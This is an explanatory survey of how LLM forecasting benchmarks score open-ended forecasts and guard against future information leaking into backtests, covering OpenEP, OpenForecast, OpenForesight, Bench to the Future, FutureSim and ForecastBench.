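A quantile forecast can be scored for calibration and width together. The 90% quantile is the number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the 50% quantile is the median. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, name pinball loss as the common way to score such forecasts. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

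τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster has to predict how many seats a party will win, and the party wins 60.

| Quantile | Forecast | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 0.1 × (60 − 40) | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 × (60 − 50) | 5 |
| 90% | 70 | 0.1 × (70 − 60) | 1 |

The total is 8. A vaguer forecaster who answers 0, 50 and 100 gets 15, and an overconfident one who answers 48, 50 and 52 gets 13.4. All three give the same median, so their scores differ only because of how well they judged their uncertainty.

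Honest quantiles give the lowest expected loss. Raising q by one seat adds 1 − τ to the loss if the outcome is below q and subtracts τ if it is above. If F(q) is the probability that the outcome will be at most q, the expected change is

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The expected loss is lowest when F(q) = τ, which makes q the τ-quantile. At τ = 0.5, pinball loss is half the absolute distance between the forecast and the answer, so forecasters also minimize their expected loss on Autocast's distance measure by reporting their median.

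Xu and colleagues name the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. Both scores are in the units of the question, so a miss of 10,000 disease cases would far outweigh a miss of ten seats unless the benchmark rescales them. ForecastBench's organizers plan to add quantile questions, and they will have to deal with this difference in scale if those questions cover different subjects.

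### Why free text needs a judge

Researchers have a second language model, the judge, decide whether a free-text forecast means the same thing as the recorded answer, because checking for an exact text match is unreliable. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A model might answer "the FBI" or "F.B.I.", and a program looking for an exact match would reject both.

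A forecast that uses an equivalent name for the recorded answer is easy to mark. Marking is harder when the forecast is right but less detailed than the recorded answer, or right in a way that the answer key does not include. OpenEP, OpenForecast and OpenForesight treat these two cases differently.

### OpenEP

*OpenEP* (Guan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) started from popular topics on Google News and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. GPT-4 wrote questions about when and where an event would happen, how it would develop and end, what effects it would have and how people would respond. Two experts checked the questions. Models answered on the day the questions were written, so OpenEP was a live benchmark. It has 869 Chinese and 114 English questions from June and July 2024, all about the following 15 days.

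After the 15 days, GPT-4 searched the news for reports of the outcome, and the experts picked out the relevant passages as the answer. For questions about timing, models chose one of three five-day periods or "no outcome". GPT-4 marked all other forecasts for accuracy, completeness, relevance, specificity and reasonableness.

A forecast gets full marks for accuracy if it matches at least one aspect of the outcome, which favours long answers that cover many possibilities. It can also score well on reasonableness without coming true, because that mark depends on whether the prediction is coherent and plausible. *ForestCast*, a later project built on 12,406 chains of news events, also assesses both the quality and the accuracy of predictions.

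OpenEP's scoring formula uses the probabilities GPT-4 assigns to its own marks, but not the forecaster's confidence. The best overall scores were about 47 out of 100 on the Chinese questions and 46 on the English ones, both from GPT-3.5 with a system that searched for news about the people and organizations involved. These scores combine correctness with style, so they are not the percentage of forecasts that came true.

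### OpenForecast

Wang and colleagues used language models to turn Wikipedia articles and news reports into timelines of 43,417 events between 1950 and 2024, such as wars, elections and disasters. To make a question, they cut a timeline at some date, gave the model being tested the earlier part, and used what followed as the answer. Some questions ask for one detail, such as a place or a person. Others ask for everything that will happen on a given day, or for the whole course of events after the cut.

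A forecast of the last two kinds is a list, and so is the answer. The judge, Llama-3-8B, compares each predicted event with the answer list. Wikipedia leaves out many true events, so the system also searches the web for evidence about the predictions that did not match. It then calculates

precision = (matched + supported) / (matched + supported + false),

recall = (matched + supported) / (matched + supported + missed),

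where "supported" counts the predictions that only the web search confirmed and "missed" counts the listed events that the model failed to predict.

Suppose the answer list has five events and a model predicts ten. Three predictions match the list, web sources support four others, and three are false. The usual formulas count only the matches, so precision is 30%, recall is 60% and the F1 score is 40%. The new formulas give 70%, 78% and 74%. They correct for gaps in the answer list, but they also make it easy to raise a score by adding safe predictions. If the model adds ten, such as that foreign leaders will express concern, and web sources support them all, its F1 score rises to 87%, even though it has still predicted only three of the five events recorded in the timeline.

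The main results use human marks instead of the judge's, on 100 questions of each open type. The best models got 63.5% of the single details right and had F1 scores of 57.2% for events on a given day and 50.7% for the longer course of events. OpenForecast cannot measure calibration because the models did not give probabilities. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the models' forecasts were pessimistic, often predicting that a protest would bring down the government or a border clash would become a large war.

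### OpenForesight

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, by Chandak, Goel and colleagues, keeps the answers short and adds probabilities. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko). The question comes with a short background, resolution criteria and the required answer format, here a full name.

The researchers built the OpenForesight training set from 248,321 news articles. DeepSeek V3 wrote about three questions for each article, and a second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer. The second model then chose the best remaining question from each article. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer, so the same model rewrote them, and a program discarded any that still contained it. After the researchers removed questions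 with numerical answers and questions about older events, 52,183 remained, 7% of the number first written. *Curating the Future*, the paper's 2026 conference version, reports that models became worse when trained on the uncurated questions.

Some weak questions remained. One of the five examples the paper summarizes asks which country will receive water from the Lesotho–Botswana transfer scheme, so the question contains its own answer, Botswana. For the separate test set, the researchers used a stronger model to write 1,000 questions about May to August 2025, then filtered them by machine and by hand. They rejected questions that had several right answers or whose answers were already established, and kept 302.

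For each question, the forecaster gives its best guess and the probability q that the guess is right. The score is

2q − q² if the guess is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

Higher is better, and a forecast with q = 0 scores zero whatever the guess. If the guess really has a probability r of being right, the expected score is

r(2q − q²) − (1 − r)q² = 2rq − q²,

which is highest at q = r, where it equals r². The forecaster therefore does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its true probability. Chandak and colleagues call this a Brier score, but it runs from −1 to 1, so readers cannot compare it with Brier scores from yes-or-no questions.

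One question asked which country would face a new 25% American tariff by the end of July 2025. The correct answer was India. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B answered South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. Late in training, it answered China with 30% confidence and scored −0.09, which is better because it was less confident in a wrong answer.

The score depends only on the first guess. Two forecasters who each give South Korea 40% get the same mark, even if one also gives India 35% and the other never considered it. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and suggest asking for several guesses in future.

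The score also gives little reward for a sensible guess on a hard question. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.01. When the researchers trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a point for each correct answer cut this to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so it leaves the incentive to state an honest probability unchanged.

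The fully trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, got 33% of the test questions right. Its probability score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, although several other models were more accurate. In a separate experiment, training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open questions raised its score on open questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training it on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised that score only to 0.004. Training on open questions alone did not help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The two forms seem to require partly different skills, so a good result on one is weak evidence of skill at the other.

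### How often the judge is right

The three projects compared their judges with people in different ways.

| Project | Judge | What people checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEP | GPT-4 | 50 forecasts, on every quality except accuracy | Rank correlation of about 0.45 |
| OpenForecast | Llama-3-8B, with web search for lists | 100 questions of each open type | Closest of the automatic methods tested, with small differences in how models ranked |
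| OpenForesight | Llama-4-Scout | Answers from two models to 207 questions | Over 95% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-4 and the people ranked the forecasts in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. Guan and colleagues call 0.45 reasonably valid, but it leaves a lot of disagreement. Nobody checked the marks GPT-4 gave for accuracy, the quality that matters most in a forecast.

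OpenForesight's high agreement is probably due largely to its short answers. Deciding whether two names refer to the same person is far easier than deciding whether a paragraph describes what happened. The researchers checked the marks themselves, which is a small weakness. An error rate of 5% would affect about 15 of the 302 test answers, so marking errors could produce a gap of two or three points between models if they favoured one model.

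OpenForecast's judge made a more worrying kind of mistake: it accepted predictions that were merely plausible or pessimistic, without evidence that they had come true. Wang and colleagues found this in about half of the cases where its F1 score differed from the human score by more than 0.3. If the forecaster and judge share a bias toward pessimism, the judge will accept the mistakes that the forecaster is most likely to make.

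Human marking can be lenient as well. The graduate students who marked OpenForecast could accept a prediction that no source confirmed, as long as it did not contradict known facts and they could infer that it was correct. This may explain why Llama-2-7B got 62.0% on the open questions about single details but only 52.5% on questions of the same kind with four options, which should have been easier. The small sample and the model's difficulty with the multiple-choice format could also have contributed.

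### Attempts to make marking more reliable

Chandak and colleagues used one judge in training and another in testing, so that a model could not improve its test score by learning weaknesses specific to the training judge. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers. Using different judges does not guard against mistakes that both make.

They also tried to make sure that each question has only one correct answer, and the question states how precise the answer must be. This helps with differing levels of detail, but some cases still need judgment. When the answer to a question about the new pope's name was "Leo XIV", a judge would still have to decide whether to accept "Leo". Matching also works badly for dates. One question asked when New York City would certify the results of its Democratic mayoral primary. The answer was 15 July and the model said 15 August, but matching would have marked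 16 July just as wrong. Scoring a quantile forecast would have given credit for being close.

*Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) reused OpenEP but extracted its answers again to make marking more reliable. It also dropped the questions about times and places, partly because they were so uncertain. The remaining questions may be easier to mark, but leaving out events because they are hard to predict makes the benchmark a less complete test of forecasting.

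*LEAP* (2026) avoids the judge by going back to fixed answer formats. A program can then score the probabilities directly, but the forecaster no longer has to come up with the possible answers. The 347 tasks include both questions from the live benchmark FutureX and rewritten search puzzles that were never forecasts. People checked that the wrong options were plausible and that later information was unlikely to leak in.

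## Can a test on past events keep the future out?

Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, and live tests produce outcomes slowly. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known human forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents and benchmarks. Metaculus has scored about 12,000 in a decade. A developer who changes a prompt wants to know the same day whether the forecasts improved. Waiting doesn't give a fair comparison either, because, as FutureSearch points out, nobody can go back and run the old prompt on last quarter's live questions.

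Small improvements also take many questions to detect. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,417 resolved questions and kept everything else the same. The Brier score improved by 0.009, with a margin of error of 0.007. With 100 questions, the margin would have been about 0.026, too wide to show the improvement.

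Researchers therefore keep using backtests, which supply thousands of outcomes at once, and try to prevent leaks by controlling the choice of questions, the search results and the training data.

### Logical leakage

Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, but she died in 2022, so a researcher building a backtest in 2025 could include the question as resolved. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025, and that the question already has an answer, can deduce that it is No. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. It can also reveal a Yes, as the early resolve date of the Starship question did.

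One question in Halawi and colleagues' dataset, for example, asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Such questions could have a modest but not negligible effect on scores. If a system answers them perfectly instead of scoring 0.18 on them, its average improves by 0.007 when they make up 3.8% of the test, the minimum share that Paleka and colleagues found in that dataset. The improvement is 0.018 when they make up 10%, the minimum for an early version of PROPHET. Halawi and colleagues' system was 0.030 behind the crowd, so removing the leak could only make it look worse. But a gap of 0.01 between two models could arise because only one of them inferred that the test used past events.

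Researchers can fix this by including a question only if they could by now have confirmed the answer, whatever it turned out to be. They could not have included the question about the Queen until 2026. This rule excludes most long-range questions, which are already scarce.

### What date-limited search lets through

Most backtests let the model search for news and rely on a date filter to exclude anything published after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to those dated between January and September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize.

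The ranking of search results can also leak information, as in the search for "wuhan". With results limited to before 2022, a search for "October 7" ranked articles about conflict in the Middle East prominently, although the Hamas attack on Israel on that date did not happen until 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned ordinary results about the date and did not mention the Battle of Waterloo. The comparison suggests that later events affected the ranking, but proving this would require the rankings that the search engine would have produced at the time.

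In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is. For each of 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, they fetched about 100 pages through Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then rated each page from 0 (no relevant information from after that day) to 4 (the answer itself).

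| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a strong clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

People who checked 134 of the ratings agreed with the model on 76% of them, and most disagreements were by one step.

The later information got in in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, which settled a question from 2021 about North Korea. The text of a 2016 article contained nothing new, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023. Another page mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023 even though it gave 2020 as the year of its last update, so checking that date would not have caught the problem. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United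 States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, and that absence answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Search results for older questions leaked more often, since publishers have had longer to update the pages. On Google, 46% of the pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 questions.

El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which the search had found at least one page with the answer. It scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that gave strong clues or the answer. A typical backtest would be inflated less, because the researchers chose questions known to leak and, for the last score, removed all the other pages. Of the roughly 100 pages found for each question, an average of 2.6 contained the answer. A system that read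 15 of the 100 at random would find an answer page about a third of the time, though search engines probably rank such pages near the top.

A second filter can check the text of each page. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, found Brave's search date filter fairly reliable but still needed a content filter after it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) filters both the short extracts in search results and the full pages an agent opens, since either can contain the answer.

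Paleka and colleagues describe how such filters can make a backtest easier than the original task. Suppose an article first suggested the wrong outcome, and its publisher later added the right one. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but the filter removes the article altogether.

### Unreliable knowledge cutoffs

A model can also have learned the outcome in training. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. They do not treat this as proof that the model was trained on later data, because newspapers had discussed a possible November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the date.

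Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not as guarantees for researchers. A date may cover only the main stage of training, while later stages add newer text. Companies also put recent facts into a chatbot's hidden instructions. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question.

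Some developers don't publish a cutoff. FutureSearch estimated the cutoffs of three models without a published one by asking them about events from successive months and noting the last month for which each model answered correctly. When it asked the models directly for their cutoffs, two gave dates that were months away from its estimates, and the third never gave one.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

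Researchers often instruct a model to use only what it knew on a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that this instruction closed only about half of the performance gap between questions whose answers a model might know and questions about later events.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for later knowledge in the explanations that models give for their forecasts. They split each explanation into single claims, found the earliest date on which each claim could have been public knowledge, and estimated how much it affected the forecast. The estimate is a Shapley value, which is a claim's average effect over all the orders in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is

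Σᵢ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|,

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim comes from after the forecast date and 0 if it does not. If three claims have values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and only the second comes from the future, the rate is 30%.

Researchers tested three models on 1,942 Autocast questions, whose answers the models could have learned in training, and on 827 ForecastBench questions about events after all three models' training cutoffs.

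| | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to keep to the date, older questions | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Told to keep to the date, newer questions | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| With date-limited search, older questions | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| With date-limited search, newer questions | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Despite the instruction, the models still used information from after the forecast date on the older questions. The outcomes of the newer questions could not have been in their training data, so nearly all the leakage in the last row must come from search.

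Zhang and colleagues also built a system, TimeSPEC, that checks each claim, searches again if it finds later information, and makes the final forecast from the claims that pass. It reduced leakage on the older questions to between 0.8% and 1.8%.

These rates cover only what a model writes down. A model that remembers the outcome can support it with reasons that were all available at the time. In one test, when Qwen reviewed its own claims without search, its leakage rate fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score hardly changed, from 0.195 to 0.201. Either the leaked claims had made little difference to its forecasts, or the model was still using what it remembered.

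### Estimating how much a score is inflated

The usual check for remembered answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that accuracy without search was lower for events after the cutoff, so it reports results that exclude possibly contaminated questions.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that scores can fall in this way without any leak. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did better on the earlier half, relative to the crowd, by as much as 0.061. None of the outcomes could have been in the models' training data, but that data is more informative about the weeks after the cutoff than about the following year. By the same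 reasoning, similar scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leaks.

Even a vague memory can distort a score. Zhang and Stadie write the leaked forecast as a mixture, (1 − w)h + wo, where h is the honest forecast, o is the outcome, and w is the weight of the memory, from 0 to 1. The error is then (1 − w)(h − o), and the Brier score is

(1 − w)²(h − o)².

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give 40% to an event that then happens. With w = 0.5, its forecast rises to 70% and its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement it would get with w = 1. The improvement is largest for surprising, widely reported outcomes, because surprise makes (h − o)² large and wide reporting makes the outcome more likely to be in the training data.

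Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate the inflation. One is to look for a sudden jump in the Brier score at the cutoff, assuming that general knowledge fades gradually while memory of outcomes ends abruptly at that date. The other is to compare the model with a second model that cannot have seen any of the answers. If the first model's score is 0.05 worse after the cutoff and the second model's is 0.03 worse on the same questions, the estimated inflation is the difference, 0.02.

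Both methods found leaks that the researchers had planted in one of two otherwise identical models. In leading commercial models, the methods found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspect under the usual check. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, small leaks can go undetected, and the comparison fails if the two models' knowledge fades at different rates.

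### The "superhuman" forecaster

In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 report from the Center for AI Safety, Phan, Khoja and colleagues tested their system on resolved questions. They limited its search by date and filtered out articles that obviously contained later information.

Critics responded within weeks. Danny Halawi objected that GPT-4o's knowledge could extend past its stated cutoff. Bosse and three colleagues from FutureSearch wrote a rebuttal, *Contra Papers Claiming Superhuman AI Forecasting*. Liptay and colleagues, also from FutureSearch, now say that leakage in Phan and colleagues' approach has been documented. FutureSearch is not a neutral critic, because it offers its own forecasting service, but an independent audit by El Lahib and colleagues supports the general objection to date filters.

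None of this shows how well the system would have done on a clean test. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing the flaws they describe would lower the reported scores. They argue that the system could have used shortcuts, so its scores cannot establish that it was better than people. That is a sound reason to reject the claim in the report's title, but the system may still have been good.

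### The AIA Forecaster

A later paper, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), has better evidence for its claim. It describes a system from Bridgewater, an investment firm, that had a Brier score of 0.1076 on 498 questions from a July 2024 round of ForecastBench. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.1110. The difference could easily be chance, and Alur and colleagues claim only that the two are statistically indistinguishable.

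Ten agents first search the news and forecast independently. A supervisor agent identifies their disagreements, runs more searches to settle them, and replaces the average forecast only if it is highly confident in the change. A formula then moves the result away from 50%:

log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p)).

The formula turns 70% into 81%, to correct for the excessive caution Alur and colleagues found in language models. A single agent scored 0.1182, and averaging ten agents improved that to 0.1140. The supervisor brought the score to 0.1125, and the formula brought it to 0.1076. The system would have been slightly behind the superforecasters without the formula, but the full system stayed ahead even when Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' numbers.

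Very little leakage could explain a lead this small. Over 498 questions, a difference of 0.0034 adds up to 1.7, about what a forecaster gains by replacing seven guesses of 50% with perfect answers.

Alur and colleagues had a language model check search results for information from after the forecast date, then reviewed 502 of its verdicts by hand. They estimate that 1.65% of results contained such leaks. The hand review suggests a slightly higher rate, since it found leaks in 9 of the 421 results (2.1%) that the model had judged clean. These rates are per result, and each forecast draws on many results. If ten agents each received five results and leaks occurred at random, more than half of the questions would have at least one leak. The share would be lower if leaks cluster on a few questions, as seems likely.

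They then tested how much the leaks mattered, using a version of the system without the supervisor or the formula. Removing every flagged result changed its score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. Both results suggest that leakage had little effect, but both tests rely on a model that missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the hand check. The second test, called "worst-case", was also milder than its name implies. Its change of 0.0007 over 498 questions is what would result from replacing one or two perfect forecasts with 50%.

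Logical leakage may also have contributed. The round includes questions with deadlines as late as 2050, and Alur and colleagues say that all the events resolved by June 2025, so the answer to any question about whether something will happen by 2050 would have to be Yes. They mention only "a few" such questions, but a few could matter when the lead is equivalent to seven questions.

The system did worse on a harder set that Alur and colleagues made from 322 actively traded prediction markets, with five forecast dates for each. It scored 0.1258, compared with 0.1106 for the market price. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price did not.

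Alur and colleagues also ran the system on markets that were still open in August 2025, so the outcomes could not leak. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111, but they say the sample is too small to show which forecast better. Without search, the system did much worse on the same markets, scoring 0.3609. Search therefore helped even when it could not reveal the outcome, which makes it unlikely that the system's skill came mostly from leakage. No superforecasters took part, so the test could not confirm that the system matches them.

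### Frozen web pages

Saving the web pages before the outcome is known is a more thorough way to keep search results from leaking it. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) did this for 299 questions in *Bench to the Future*, storing tens of thousands of pages for each. Agents search the stored pages instead of the live web, so researchers can test each new model under the same conditions. They report results comparable to those of live forecasts made with internet access.

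Its successor, Bench to the Future 2, uses 1,417 of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated in autumn 2025, before the events. Liptay and colleagues removed the others for problems such as ambiguous criteria or an outcome that was knowable when the question was asked. Each question has about 10,100 stored pages. About 27% of the questions resolved Yes, so forecasting that rate for every question would score 0.198.

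| Model | Brier score with its own research | Brier score with research supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but Gemini was better when all four had the same research summaries. This suggests that Opus led because it found better evidence. A system that combined several forecasts and corrected for known biases scored 0.119.

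Fixed evidence also lets researchers rerun an agent to see whether it repeats a mistake. In one case, Nigeria's university lecturers had begun a two-week warning strike, and their union president said of the next phase that there would be "no going back". Opus's forecast for a further long strike was 72% on one run and 75% on another. The combined system's forecast was 30%, and its rationale cited progress in negotiations. The union suspended the strike and later signed an agreement.

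Collecting the pages ahead of time keeps later information out of their text, but not out of the order in which agents see them. FutureSearch says this method guarantees "no leakage of the future", but the search tool, RetroSearch, sends each query to today's Google, removes every page that is not in the stored collection, and writes new extracts from the stored versions. An article that became important later can therefore still appear near the top of the results.

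Using stored pages also cannot remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 on these questions, so Liptay and colleagues compared only models with earlier cutoffs.

The same problem affects Bench to the Future 3, which has 2,386 questions asked in late April and May 2026. On its yes-or-no questions, FutureSearch reports scores of 0.116 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.137, but it ran on a low reasoning setting and the Claude models on a very high one, so the comparison is not fair.

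FutureSearch checked Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026, for leaks. The model could not name the winners of five events from that month, including the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. It made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models, and the sources behind its biggest wins all predated the questions. FutureSearch also notes that the model's lead was no larger on questions close to its cutoff. This is weaker evidence, because Zhang and Stadie found that level scores do not prove a test is clean. The checks make it unlikely that the model remembered outcomes, but FutureSearch acknowledges that it still had the advantage of knowing more about the spring of 2026.

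*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes another drawback of a frozen collection: an agent can find only what the benchmark's creators chose to save. Opus 4.6 was run eight times on 200 difficult questions from Bench to the Future 2, and for 45% of the questions, its forecast was on the wrong side of 50% every time. Liptay and colleagues cannot tell whether the stored pages lacked the evidence, the agent reasoned badly, or the outcomes were simply unlikely. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* introduces FABench, which combines an archive with date-limited access to the live web. This lets agents search more widely but brings back the risk of edited pages.

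### Replaying the news day by day

Human forecasters revise their forecasts as news arrives, but most backtests collect only one forecast per question. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the period from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. An agent can search the news up to the simulated date, change any of its forecasts, and move to the next day. When a question resolves, the agent receives the answer and can use it in later forecasts.

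The 330 questions come from Al Jazeera articles and have free-text answers. An agent can give up to five possible answers with a probability for each, whereas the earlier OpenForesight benchmark accepted only one guess. The score for a question is

1 − Σ(p − o)²,

where the sum runs over the agent's answers and the correct one, and o is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. An agent that gives 50% to the correct answer and 30% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.66. Higher is better, and making no forecast scores zero.

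GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer correct on 25% of the questions. It was often overconfident, giving a probability of at least 50% to 27% of its wrong final answers. The open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, scored below zero with their standard software, which is worse than making no forecasts. Their scores rose above zero with software that Goel and colleagues designed for the task, which included a structured memory. The benchmark therefore tests the software used to run a model as well as the model itself.

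FutureSim blocks most of the ways that search can reveal later events. Its 7.36 million articles come from Common Crawl News, an archive that saves copies of articles with reliable dates and does not update them. The agents have no web access and cannot open the folders for later dates. The search tool runs locally and uses a model from 2025 to match queries with articles, so knowledge of later events cannot affect how it ranks news from early 2026.

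The questions can still reveal later events. A language model wrote them from articles about the outcomes, and all of them are open from the first simulated day. One question concerned the winner of Portugal's presidential runoff. If its wording mentioned the runoff, agents could learn in December that no candidate would win the first round in January.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Polymarket questions, which people wrote before the events. It replays 1,568 events from June 2025 to June 2026, using 18.8 million articles from the same news archive. Every model forecasts an event on the same dates, whereas agents in FutureSim choose when to update a forecast. The number of dates is the square root of the number of available days, rounded and kept between 3 and 10, so an event with 30 available days gets five.

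Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on the latest 230 events. The scores below sum the squared errors for all the options, as ForecastQA's did, so they are higher than ordinary Brier scores.

| | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no research | 0.650 | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with research | 0.554 | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with research and its earlier notes | 0.546 | 57.6% |
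| Market price | 0.498 | 64.5% |

Research improved all 12 models, but none matched the market. With research, the models' average score improved from 0.670 on the earliest third of each event's forecast dates to 0.606 on the latest third. The market's score improved from 0.597 to 0.438, so its lead more than doubled as news arrived. Without research, the models' average stayed close to 0.769, about the score that equal probabilities would get. This is good evidence against widespread memory of the outcomes, because a model that remembered them would have done well without articles.

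The comparison with the market is biased in the models' favour. Ye and colleagues removed events where the market was already nearly certain and right, but events where it was nearly certain and wrong could stay. This makes the market look less accurate than it was, though it still beat the models.

Dating the articles remains a weak point. Forecast-Dojo uses the date in each page's metadata, or the archive's own record if that date is missing. El Lahib and colleagues found pages whose stated dates were wrong by years. The archive's saved copies do not change, but an editor could have updated an article between its stated date and the day the archive saved it.

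### Invented worlds

ForecastBench-Sim uses questions about invented worlds instead of real events. The outcomes have never been reported, so neither search results nor memorized facts about real events can supply them. However, Goel and colleagues argue that simulated environments are imperfect substitutes for real societies, because people or models have designed how they work. A model could do well by working out the rules of the simulation and still forecast real governments or markets poorly. To find out whether the skill carries over, researchers would have to compare how models rank in the simulation with how they rank on live questions.

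## How does ForecastBench test models on events that have not happened yet?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has run the live benchmark ForecastBench since July 2024. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid using question sets that expire and relying on knowledge cutoffs that may be wrong. They add that developers have a financial interest in high scores and can inflate them in ways that outsiders struggle to detect. Asking new questions every two weeks avoids these problems, but developers must wait weeks for the first scores and ten years for the last.

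### One round from start to finish

ForecastBench takes its questions from a question bank that a program updates daily at midnight UTC. The program adds questions from nine sources, records new prices and outcomes, and removes questions that are invalid or have resolved. GPT-4o-mini sorts the rest by subject and filters out low-quality ones.

ForecastBench holds a new round every other Sunday. The table applies the timetable from *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, to the round of 28 September 2025.

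| Date | What the organizers do |
|---|---|
| 18 September | Draw the questions from the bank |
| 28 September, 00:00 UTC | Publish the questions |
| 28 September, 23:59 UTC | Stop accepting forecasts |
| 29 September | Publish the forecasts |
| 12 October | Start scoring them |
| 17 November | Add new models to the main leaderboard |

The ten days before publication leave time to survey human forecasters on the same questions. Developers get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so the market prices and data values supplied with them are usually ten days old by the time a model answers.

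The short window also makes it hard for a team to fill in the answers by hand. A round originally had 1,000 questions, most of which asked for several probabilities. That required about 11,250 forecasts, according to conference slides from the ForecastBench (2025) team, or one every eight seconds for 24 hours. Rounds now have 500 questions and need at most 2,250 forecasts, or one every 38 seconds. A large team could manage that, so the short window now gives less protection against answering by hand.

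### Market questions and dataset questions

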